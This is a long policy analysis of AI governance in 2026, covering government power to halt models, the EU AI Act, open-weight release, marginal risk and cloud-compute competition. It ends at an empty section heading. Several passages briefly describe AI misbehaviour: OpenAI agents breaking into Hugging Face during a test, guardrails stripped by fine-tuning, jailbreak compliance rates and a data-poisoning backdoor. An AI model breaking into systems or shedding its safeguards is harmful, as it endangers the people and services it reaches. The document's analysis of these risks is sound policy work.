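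The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government can do this without a statute, a threshold or published reasons, and that a president could use the power to punish a company for its politics. Conner's example is an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Cato goes too far in claiming that secrecy leaves a company no way to reach the courts, because Legion LegalTech sued over the June order. Secrecy does make such a case harder to win.

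A large American developer of closed models now has good reason to wait for Washington's approval before release, and that pressure can fairly be called licensing. But the arrangement lacks the published criteria, deadline, reasons for refusal and right of appeal that a licence applicant can normally expect. The public does not get the full benefit of licensing either, because voluntary review cannot bind an unwilling developer, which is Just Security's main complaint about it. A reckless company with good lawyers could release its model anyway and challenge the export order that followed, and it might well win on the statutory arguments.

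Conner wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He would apply these safeguards to open-weight models too. He regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act is the kind of published statute that Washington's critics ask for, but it does not require approval before release. A developer that meets its duties under the Act can put a general-purpose model on the European market without permission, and the European Commission can intervene afterwards.

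The Act covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

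The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

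The exemption for open-source models frees a developer from preparing technical documentation and informing downstream companies, and a developer outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Meta's licence probably does not qualify because it requires a separate agreement for heavy users. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the most capable open models carry the same duties as closed ones, which is close to the opposite of the American framework.

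Article 93 gives the Commission its strongest power. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and the Commission can demand access to the model for that evaluation. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer and make binding any promises the developer offers there. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure, but the Commission can skip this step in an urgent case.

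Requests under Article 93 are backed by fines. A developer that refuses a requested measure, breaches its duties or denies access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. The Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. No Article 93 measure or fine on a model developer under the Act appears to have become public by early December. The Act shows that a legislature can specify criteria, procedure and court review for a power to halt models. It is still unknown whether the Commission would use that power against a large American company, and how quickly.

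### Amodei's proposal for blocking powers

In June Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted mandatory technical testing, with a government power to block or reverse the release of models that failed, according to Turan (2026) in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. Under Anthropic's accompanying framework, the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

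Amodei's essay of 30 November goes considerably further. It gives an early outline of legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and "pacing the frontier". He describes the last as "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. A government agency or a private body that it licenses would do the testing.

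The important change is that the power would cover a model that a developer trains and uses only in its own laboratories, which approval before release does not. The EU's Act mostly does not cover such a model either, because its duties depend on placing a model on the market. Yet a model can do harm before anyone buys access to it. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Thieves can also steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a developer can use it to build a more powerful one. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to develop its successors, probably with narrow exceptions for safety work.

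A power this wide needs more procedure than a power over launches. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary with a detailed summary of the plan, lists several safeguards. The agency could block a model for unacceptable risk only through a defined administrative process. It would set its own capability thresholds and the matching safety requirements, and developers could give sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without publishing it. Conner's list, which includes court review and a congressional override, is more specific about who could stop the agency. This matters because Amodei's agency could block a model whose safeguards were too weak for its capabilities, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Such a decision would rest on a forecast, which a court would find hard to second-guess.

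Under Amodei's plan, federal law would mainly set a minimum standard that states could exceed, and a developer that complied with it could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts that mandatory testing would change much by itself, since the major laboratories already test their models before release. He also says that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it treats as the real one. If a company can satisfy a testing law with paperwork, the law adds little unless an official can fail a model and enforce that decision.

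### Whether approval would protect incumbents

Since at least October 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that will hold back its competitors. In August 2026 he called pre-release approval a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He argued that models would have to wait for tests, which would slow American progress and let China win. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, argued after the November essay that large laboratories with big legal teams would end up writing the rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

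The charge of bad faith is the weaker part of this criticism. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark sincerely believed in the dangers they described. But even a sincere proposal can protect incumbents. An established company can spread the cost of audits over billions in revenue and sell other models while a new one waits for approval, but a challenger with a single model can do neither.

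Amodei replies that the rules he supports fall "entirely or disproportionately" on frontier companies. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, which would exclude universities and ten-person startups. Hot Air objects that sample legislation Anthropic has circulated in Congress defines frontier models by the 10^25 FLOP threshold, when today's leading models take about 10^27, a hundred times as much. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. The low threshold would matter little to small firms if the bill kept the revenue and spending tests, but Hot Air's account of the draft doesn't make clear whether it does. Without those tests, the objection would have merit. The EU's 10^25 threshold has no revenue test.

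Even with the financial tests, the reply is stronger for small firms than for serious challengers. A new laboratory trying to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI must spend over $1 billion a year on research long before it earns much, so the full rules would apply to it when it is most fragile.

The thresholds also conflict with the purpose of the rules. Anthropic expects that training a dangerous model will take less compute over time. It proposes reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing the compute threshold with one based on capabilities. Once a small company can train a model that helps to build a biological weapon, lawmakers will have to extend the rules to that company or allow it to release the model untested.

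## The case for leaving open release free

Mandatory approval would most burden developers who publish their weights, because they cannot fix a model once other people have copies of it. Many of these developers, and many companies that use their models, would prefer that the government have no power over publication. They think a government worried about misuse should pursue the people who misuse models.

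Supporters of open release value it mainly for the control it gives users. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own servers, so patient records stay within the hospital, and can adapt the model to its own work. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a proposal from the conservative think tank Manhattan Institute, lists hospitals, universities and governments among the organisations that build on open models for privacy. Outside researchers can also study a downloaded model without the developer's permission.

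A downloaded model keeps running even if its developer or a government wants it stopped. Legion LegalTech and Windsurf both lost access to Claude, but they would have kept an open-weight model already on their own machines. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thinks the Fable 5 shutdown made it reasonable to worry about government limits on open models too. The Cato Institute sees open models as protection against government interference with access to information.

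Open weights also let companies build on advanced models without paying to train one. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) expect startups and researchers around the world to build mostly on open tools, which would make the suppliers of those tools very influential. They wrote the paper for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in such startups.

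### The letter of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build it, and some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 22 July a group of startups called the Little Tech Association wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to oppose a ban. AI Central reports that 179 startups backed the letter, while The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports more than 200.

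Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published a second letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Willison counted 235 names by 2 August, and the list passed 270 within two weeks of the launch. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists Amazon, SpaceX and a few European companies, such as Siemens and Nokia, but not Anthropic.

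The signatories compare open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. They argue that open models widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also say that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse" after release, but do not think this justifies a ban. They ask the US government to give startups and researchers more access to compute, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions", but do not explain when restrictions would no longer be premature.

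They also ask officials not to confuse distillation, which developers routinely use to improve models, with unlawful copying of closed models. NDTV Profit's *Kimi Effect?* observes that they mention neither Moonshot nor China, but Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions while the White House decided how to respond to Chinese models.

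Some good evidence supports the security argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, the company's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to the Manhattan Institute, the staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers. A closed developer can reply that it offers vetted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing, but this is little help to a company that has not been vetted when it is attacked.

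The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. Programmers can find flaws in software by reading its source code, but nobody can yet find a model's flaws by reading its weights. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents planted a backdoor in a language model. It says that verifying that a downloaded model has no such backdoor is challenging, "if not impossible". Publishing the weights does let many more people test a model, and some research needs the weights themselves, but people can do much of the ordinary testing through hosted access.

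Most signatories had a commercial reason to sign. Nvidia sells chips, which every company that runs its own model needs. Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines for both open and closed models. Palantir had announced that it would work with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for US agencies, and AI Central reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had attacked the closed laboratories' pricing on television at the start of July. OpenAI and Google, which sell mainly closed models, had less to gain, but the letter does not commit any signatory to publish anything.

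Good free models compete with Anthropic's hosted models, and David Sacks again accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Both sides have a lot of money at stake, so the signatories' motives are a poor guide to whether they are right.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered in a 27 July post on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. Whether the weights are public makes no difference to that danger, because the worst model might be one that a state trains in secret for its army.

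His second fear is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may carry more risk than closed models in these cases. But he argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He accepts that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition.

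Amodei wants three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, deterring industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. AI Central notes that the measures on chips and distillation also protect Anthropic's investment in training. Mandatory testing, however, would also apply to Claude.

He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he does not accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He thinks testing should settle such questions.

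Amodei is further from the signatories than his rejection of a ban suggests. A test that treats every model alike could still fail an open model and pass a closed one with the same abilities, because the closed developer can count its monitoring and its power to close accounts as safeguards. Above some level of capability, mandatory testing with a power to block release would then amount to a ban on publishing weights. Amodei leaves room for this result when he writes that the risk of open models should emerge from testing. The signatories could reasonably object that they care more about how safe a model must be to pass than about whether it is tested.

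### Marginal risk

Supporters of open release usually want critics to show marginal risk, which is the harm that publishing a particular model makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, older open models and existing tools such as search engines. If a model explains something that anyone can find in a library, publishing it adds almost no harm. The comparison must also count the harm that publication prevents, since defenders get the weights too.

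Anthropic used the same reasoning when it defended Fable 5 in June, and the Biden administration used it when it exempted weaker closed models from the AI Diffusion Rule.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied the test to open weights in a July 2024 report. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, build the capacity to evaluate them and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

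Some of that evidence has changed. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If that lag holds, open models will match the hacking skill of July's best closed models between November 2026 and February 2027. The attack on Hugging Face has also made the danger much less hypothetical, although the agents that carried it out ran on closed models.

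The US government is also more willing to intervene now. The Commerce Department has halted a hosted model, and Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But the administration's testing framework leaves published weights alone, so American policy on open models is still roughly what the agency recommended in 2024.

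Suppose, for example, that an American laboratory was deciding in July 2026 whether to publish a model, and the worry was that a criminal gang would use it to break into company networks. If the model was about as good at hacking as the best existing open model, the gang could already download an equivalent, so publishing another would add very little harm. It would not improve defenders' abilities much either, though some would prefer an American model for other reasons.

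Now suppose that the model matched the best closed ones. If its weights were not published, the gang could still try to misuse a hosted model. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried common jailbreaks in 2025, the American reference models complied with 8% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model. A persistent gang would succeed more often than that against the American models, but the developer could notice the attempts and close the gang's account. The gang could also wait for open models to catch up, so publishing the weights would give it unmonitored use four to seven months sooner.

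The marginal risk is the damage the gang would do in those months, minus both the damage it could have done anyway with jailbroken hosted models and the damage defenders would prevent with the same weights. Both deductions are hard to estimate. The signatories and Amodei disagree mainly about the second, and the rescue of Hugging Face's investigation is only one case of defensive use.

The example also shows a weakness in the test. Each open release raises the level of what people can already do, so the next release looks less harmful by comparison. Ten developers could each publish a slightly stronger model, each correctly claim to have added little, and together make a dangerous ability available to everyone. A government that used marginal risk to judge these releases one at a time would never have grounds to object. It would also need some absolute limit, such as substantial help with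 a biological weapon.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The strongest objection to open release is that it makes mistakes permanent. Hedlin, who supports open weights, acknowledges that users can often easily remove the guardrails that stop a model from helping with hacking or bioweapons. One way is to train the model a little further on examples in which it complies with such requests. Anthropic added a new safeguard to Fable 5, but a developer cannot do this for a model whose weights it has already released.

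The Manhattan Institute replies that open models need not be less secure. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. But in a hijacking, an outsider takes over an AI agent working for somebody else, and the agent's owner wants its protections to hold. A person who wants to misuse a model has a strong reason to remove those protections, so the result is reassuring for companies that use open models but is little evidence about the risk from criminals who use them.

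Staged release is a partial answer. A developer first offers hosted access, then gives the weights to vetted researchers, and publishes them only if it finds nothing alarming. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing progressively larger versions over nine months. This gives developers time to discover unexpected abilities and warn the people who would have to defend against them. But hosted access does not show how the model behaves without its guardrails.

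Testing before publication can fill that gap if the testers attack the model as a criminal would. They should strip its safeguards, train it further on dangerous material, connect it to hacking tools, and measure what it can do. Passing with the safeguards in place is not enough for an open model, because anyone with the weights can remove them. Even a thorough test will miss some of what people later achieve with the same weights and better tools, so a developer should leave a wider safety margin for an open model than for a hosted one.

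Developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of their models, so that users have less to unlock. Amodei mentions promising research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training models in modules. Hedlin wants American laboratories to develop guardrails that users cannot easily strip out, which he thinks the United States is well placed to do. It is too early to base a policy of free release on this work.

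The remaining reply is that laboratories could publish only older models. By the time a laboratory releases last year's model, defenders have had a year to use it, and other open models may already be as capable. The delay works fairly well against cyberattacks, because companies can find and repair software flaws within months, but much less well against biological weapons, because preparing a defence takes much longer than a year. A government could sensibly leave most open releases alone and still require tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

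### Policies that promote open release

Some supporters want the government to encourage open release as well as permit it. Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to identify what holds back adoption of American open models and develop policies that help them compete. Commerce would also publish assessments of models from "foreign adversaries", covering data security, censorship, safeguards against misuse and any help the models give with chemical or biological weapons, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), published by his office.

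The bill would revive the monitoring that a Commerce Department agency recommended in 2024, but mainly for foreign models. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The complaint is self-interested but partly right, because a model's country of origin has little effect on whether it can help someone make a pathogen. But the other risks on the list, such as censorship, depend much more on who trained the model.

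The definition of a qualifying model may also be hard to apply. US persons must develop the model and make it available, and companies controlled by "covered nations" cannot qualify. But the Manhattan Institute reports that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models. Commerce would have to decide how much of the work US persons must do for such a model to qualify.

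A subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, but the full committee does not appear to have voted on it by early December. The House is slow with AI bills generally. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the floor. Evans's bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

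Hedlin proposes spending much more. The federal government would commit tens of billions of dollars in advance to American developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety, paying only on delivery and taking no shares in the companies. He would also have some agencies prefer American open models when they buy AI, and he suggests that closed laboratories sell others the right to distil their models. The payment scheme could help safety because the government could make demanding tests a condition of the money without forbidding anyone to publish, though a developer that did not want the money could skip the tests.

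The leading AI laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate on security threats without being liable for collusion. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any laboratory using the safe harbour should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. American open releases currently come at irregular intervals, so developers cannot plan around them, and many choose Chinese models.

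The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. Each must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. On the British estimate, for example, a closed model published a year after its launch would be five to eight months behind the best open models on cyber tasks. To match them, a laboratory would have to publish within about four to seven months of launch, when it would probably still be earning money from the model and worrying about distillation. Such a release would add little cybersecurity risk, because equivalent models would already be available, but the laboratory would give up a good deal.

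Whether the laboratories would accept depends on how much they need the safe harbour. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act already protects companies from antitrust enforcement when they work together against cyber threats, and the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, would extend that protection from 2025 to 2035, according to the Cato Institute. If Congress renews it separately, the laboratories will get part of what they want without publishing anything. The new safe harbour would then matter mostly for distillation, where joint action is hardest to distinguish from an agreement to keep out cheaper rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Limiting the safe harbour to sharing evidence of theft and fraudulent accounts, with no agreement on prices, customers or release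 dates, would address much of that suspicion.

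## The case for separating compute from AI developers or opening it to rivals

Running a model takes computing hardware, even if the model itself is free, and training one takes far more. Most of this hardware belongs to companies that also build models or own shares in companies that do. Some American lawyers, economists and left-wing politicians regard this as a root problem of the AI industry and want the law to change who owns compute or which customers its owners must serve.

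The argument for separation concerns how an owner allocates scarce computing capacity. Suppose a cloud provider has one batch of chips left, and two laboratories offer the same rent for it. A provider with no stake in either laboratory has no financial reason to favor one. If it owns 27% of one of them, it also gains 27 cents from every extra dollar of profit that laboratory makes, so it will prefer that laboratory even at a slightly lower rent. If it owns the laboratory outright, it gains the whole dollar and also benefits if the other laboratory's next model is late. The provider can disadvantage the rival without refusing it service, by moving it down the queue, offering it older chips or charging it more.

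*Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake valued at $135 billion. Sharma, an economist who campaigns for tougher enforcement, draws on emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough, but his worst case was that it would leave Microsoft's cloud, Azure, for Amazon's. Microsoft therefore seems to have invested partly to protect its cloud business.

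### The Federal Trade Commission's evidence

The fullest official account of these relationships is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. For the report, the FTC used its power to demand information from companies without suing them. Staff examined three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment in total, and all three cloud companies also developed their own models.

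The cloud companies' investments in AI developers gave them shares in the developers, part of the developers' revenue, and some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. When it released the staff report on these partnerships, the FTC said its staff thought they might affect other companies' access to computing resources and engineers. The staff also identified the cost of switching clouds and the cloud companies' access to developers' confidential information as possible problems.

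One finding is close to what the theory predicts. Ramzanali and Rajan relay that a large cloud provider gave a startup lower priority for its leading chips so that it could serve its partner, a big model developer. But this is a single case, and a provider with no partner might have done the same for its largest customer. Staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

The evidence since then is mixed. Ramzanali and Rajan complained in January 2026 that Amazon's and Google's clouds had Claude built in while Microsoft's did not, but Microsoft now sells Claude too. Owners of compute do sell to rivals that can pay. Google supplies Anthropic with compute although its Gemini models compete directly with Claude, and SpaceX does so although it owns xAI. Yet Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, so much of this trade is between partners. New laboratories without such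 investors would be a better test, but there is little public evidence on how they fare.

The report has led to little enforcement. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) called its significance uncertain, because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI dominance seemed to be changing the commission's priorities. Sharma mentions reports that the FTC has scrutinized Microsoft's AI and cloud practices. Neither federal agency appears to have sued over any of the three partnerships by early December 2026.

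### Limits on mergers and partnerships

The mildest remedy is to enforce merger law more strictly. In the United States, the FTC, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue under the Clayton Act of 1914, which forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. A court can block a purchase or order an investor to sell its shares. The Act also limits when one person can sit on the boards of competing companies.

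Sharma argues that the federal merger guidelines' passage on minority holdings covers Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. He points out that Microsoft executives gave their views on who should sit on OpenAI's board in November 2023, when the company briefly ousted Sam Altman. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* proposes closer scrutiny of every merger, acquisition and partnership involving the largest cloud companies.

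British experience suggests that such deals easily escape merger law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships in 2024 and 2025 and concluded that each fell outside its merger powers. It found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not moved from influence to control.

Merger law does not set a price for compute or decide who gets it first. Once a provider has sold its shares in a laboratory, it can treat that laboratory like any other customer, and the chips go to whoever pays most or signed earliest. Merger law is also hard to apply to a laboratory that a company built itself or bought long ago, so it would do more about Microsoft's stake in OpenAI than about Google's ownership of Gemini.

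### Non-discrimination duties

A non-discrimination duty would let a company keep both its cloud business and its AI laboratory. The usual justification for such a duty comes from public-utility law. Sitaraman, a Vanderbilt law professor, says the businesses this law has traditionally covered tend to share certain features. They supply an input that many other activities need, and they usually sell a service, which customers cannot trade as they could a good. Competition among them also works badly, for example because one or a few firms can serve the whole market at the lowest cost, or because switching providers is expensive.

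Rented compute resembles these businesses fairly closely. In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) point out that Americans use the cloud to file taxes, book doctors' appointments and collect government benefits. But there are several large cloud companies, so the case depends heavily on how hard it is to switch between them. Chips fit the description less well because a buyer can resell them, and open weights fit it worse still because anyone can copy them. Sitaraman therefore asks which layers of the industry need this kind of law and which of its tools suit each layer. He argues that utility law doesn't discourage investment, because a reliable input at a fair price encourages people to build businesses that depend on it.

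Asad Ramzanali, also at Vanderbilt, applied the idea to data centres in *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), which proposes neutrality rules alongside structural separation. His summary in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* notes that venture capitalists call the cloud market an oligopoly. His later paper with Rajan on AI neutrality covers companies that sell access to models. That proposal would therefore impose duties on a laboratory that rents its compute, but give it no rights against its cloud provider.

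The neutrality paper includes a draft statute adapted from the Communications Act of 1934. Under it, a model provider could not unreasonably discriminate between similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. It could charge more for faster service, but it would have to publish its prices and its rules for prioritizing and denying service. It could still refuse to serve foreign adversaries or act against fraud and security threats. The paper leaves the choice of enforcer open, and suggests the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission or a new agency, perhaps with lawsuits by states and private parties.

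The draft's clause on shortages would bar a provider from rationing compute in a way that favours its own products, its investors or companies it has invested in. The clause does not set a price or an order of priority among customers without such ties.

The rule could be hard to apply, as the Windsurf case shows. When Anthropic cut off the startup, a spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have forbidden the cut-off. That depends on whether a customer about to join a rival is "similarly situated" to other customers, and a court might well decide it is not. A customer owned by a rival is also well placed to distil the model, and the draft does not mention distillation.

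Applying the same clause to cloud providers would require them to treat their own laboratories like any other customer when chips are short. Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips, its laboratory wants 60,000, and outside customers want 80,000. Without the clause, the laboratory takes its 60,000 and outside customers share the remaining 40,000. If the provider has to cut everyone by the same proportion, the laboratory gets about 43,000 and outside customers get about 57,000, so the laboratory's next training run takes roughly 40% longer.

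But the laboratory could ask for 120,000 chips. Total demand would then be 200,000, everyone would get half of what they asked for, and the laboratory would have its 60,000 again. A regulator could stop this by basing shares on past use, which favours established customers, or on binding prepayments, which favours rich ones. American oil pipelines, which must carry any shipper's oil, have the same problem. Their federal regulator generally expects them to keep at least 10% of capacity for shippers without long-term contracts, and a cloud regulator could similarly expect providers to keep some capacity for new laboratories.

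A cloud company can still favor its own AI laboratory even if it charges everybody the same price. When Google rents chips to its own laboratory, the payment stays within Google, so the laboratory can outbid a rival and the group loses only the rent the rival would have paid. A regulator would need separate accounts for the cloud business and the laboratory, and staff who could understand both.

The government can also impose conditions as a customer, a much milder version of the same idea. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* lists the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, a bill sponsored by Republican Congressman Pat Fallon and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren that would set requirements for buying cloud services and foundation models.

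### Compelled access and competition law

A non-discrimination duty governs how a provider treats its customers, whereas compelled access requires it to serve customers it would rather turn away. A statute could reserve a share of each large data centre for rivals and have an agency set the price. Competition law already allows courts to order access in rare cases.

Some lower American courts have recognised an essential-facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist must share a facility if competitors cannot reasonably duplicate it, the monopolist has denied them its use, and sharing is feasible. The Supreme Court neither adopted nor rejected the doctrine in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A law firm that was an AT&T customer had complained that Verizon was slow to fill rivals' orders to use its telephone network. The Court ruled for Verizon, reasoning that forced sharing can weaken the incentive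 to build facilities and requires judges to act as planners, setting prices and quantities.

The Court left room for cases like *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three ski mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller neighbour and would not sell it tickets even at full price. But a laboratory that a cloud company turned away would probably lose, because no cloud company has a monopoly. Even Google owns only about a quarter of the world's AI compute. The laboratory's best chance would be against a dominant provider that had rented compute to it profitably for years and then refused to do so even at full price. The Court also saw little need for antitrust law where a regulator already supervises access, so a weak access statute could make these suits harder to win.

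European law is somewhat more generous to firms seeking access. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a dominant rival's home-delivery network, and the rival refused. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a refusal breaks competition law only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm seeking access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable to that firm's business. It was not enough that the publisher was too small to afford its own network.

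The court limited that test in the *Android Auto* case of February 2025. Google had kept an electric-car charging app from the energy company Enel X off Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that access need not be indispensable when a dominant company has built a platform for other companies to use as well as itself. The company can still refuse access for genuine security or technical reasons, and can charge an appropriate price for it.

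Cloud companies build data centres to rent them out, so *Android Auto* fits them better than *Bronner* does. Meta, which has no cloud division, could still rely on *Bronner*. But a laboratory would first have to prove that the provider was dominant. It would also have to deal with the fact that a chip rented to one laboratory is unavailable to another, whereas Google could connect one more app without disconnecting any others.

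In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on large platforms without proof of an abuse. It aimed to finish in about 12 months. A gatekeeper then has six months to comply, so even if the Commission designated them on schedule, neither company would be bound until about May 2027. The Commission also opened a third investigation, planned to last about 18 months, into whether the Act's duties suit cloud services.

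The CMA finished its own cloud investigation in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British customers' spending, and that technical barriers, fees for moving data out and Microsoft's software licensing harmed competition. It recommended considering both companies for "strategic market status", which would let the CMA write conduct rules for each. The British and European work is mainly about helping customers switch providers. That would help a laboratory unhappy with its cloud provider, but not if no provider has spare capacity.

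Setting a price for reserved capacity would also cause disputes. Utility regulators usually let a company recover its costs plus a fair return, but the largest cost here is chips, which lose value quickly. A $30,000 chip costs $10,000 a year if the regulator assumes it lasts three years, and $5,000 if it assumes six. During a shortage, any price below the market rate would attract more applicants than there are chips, including some who only want to sublet them. The agency would then need to ban resale and set a rule for choosing among applicants, which would bring the policy closer to the wartime-style allocation that the next section discusses.

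### Structural separation and the National AI Charter

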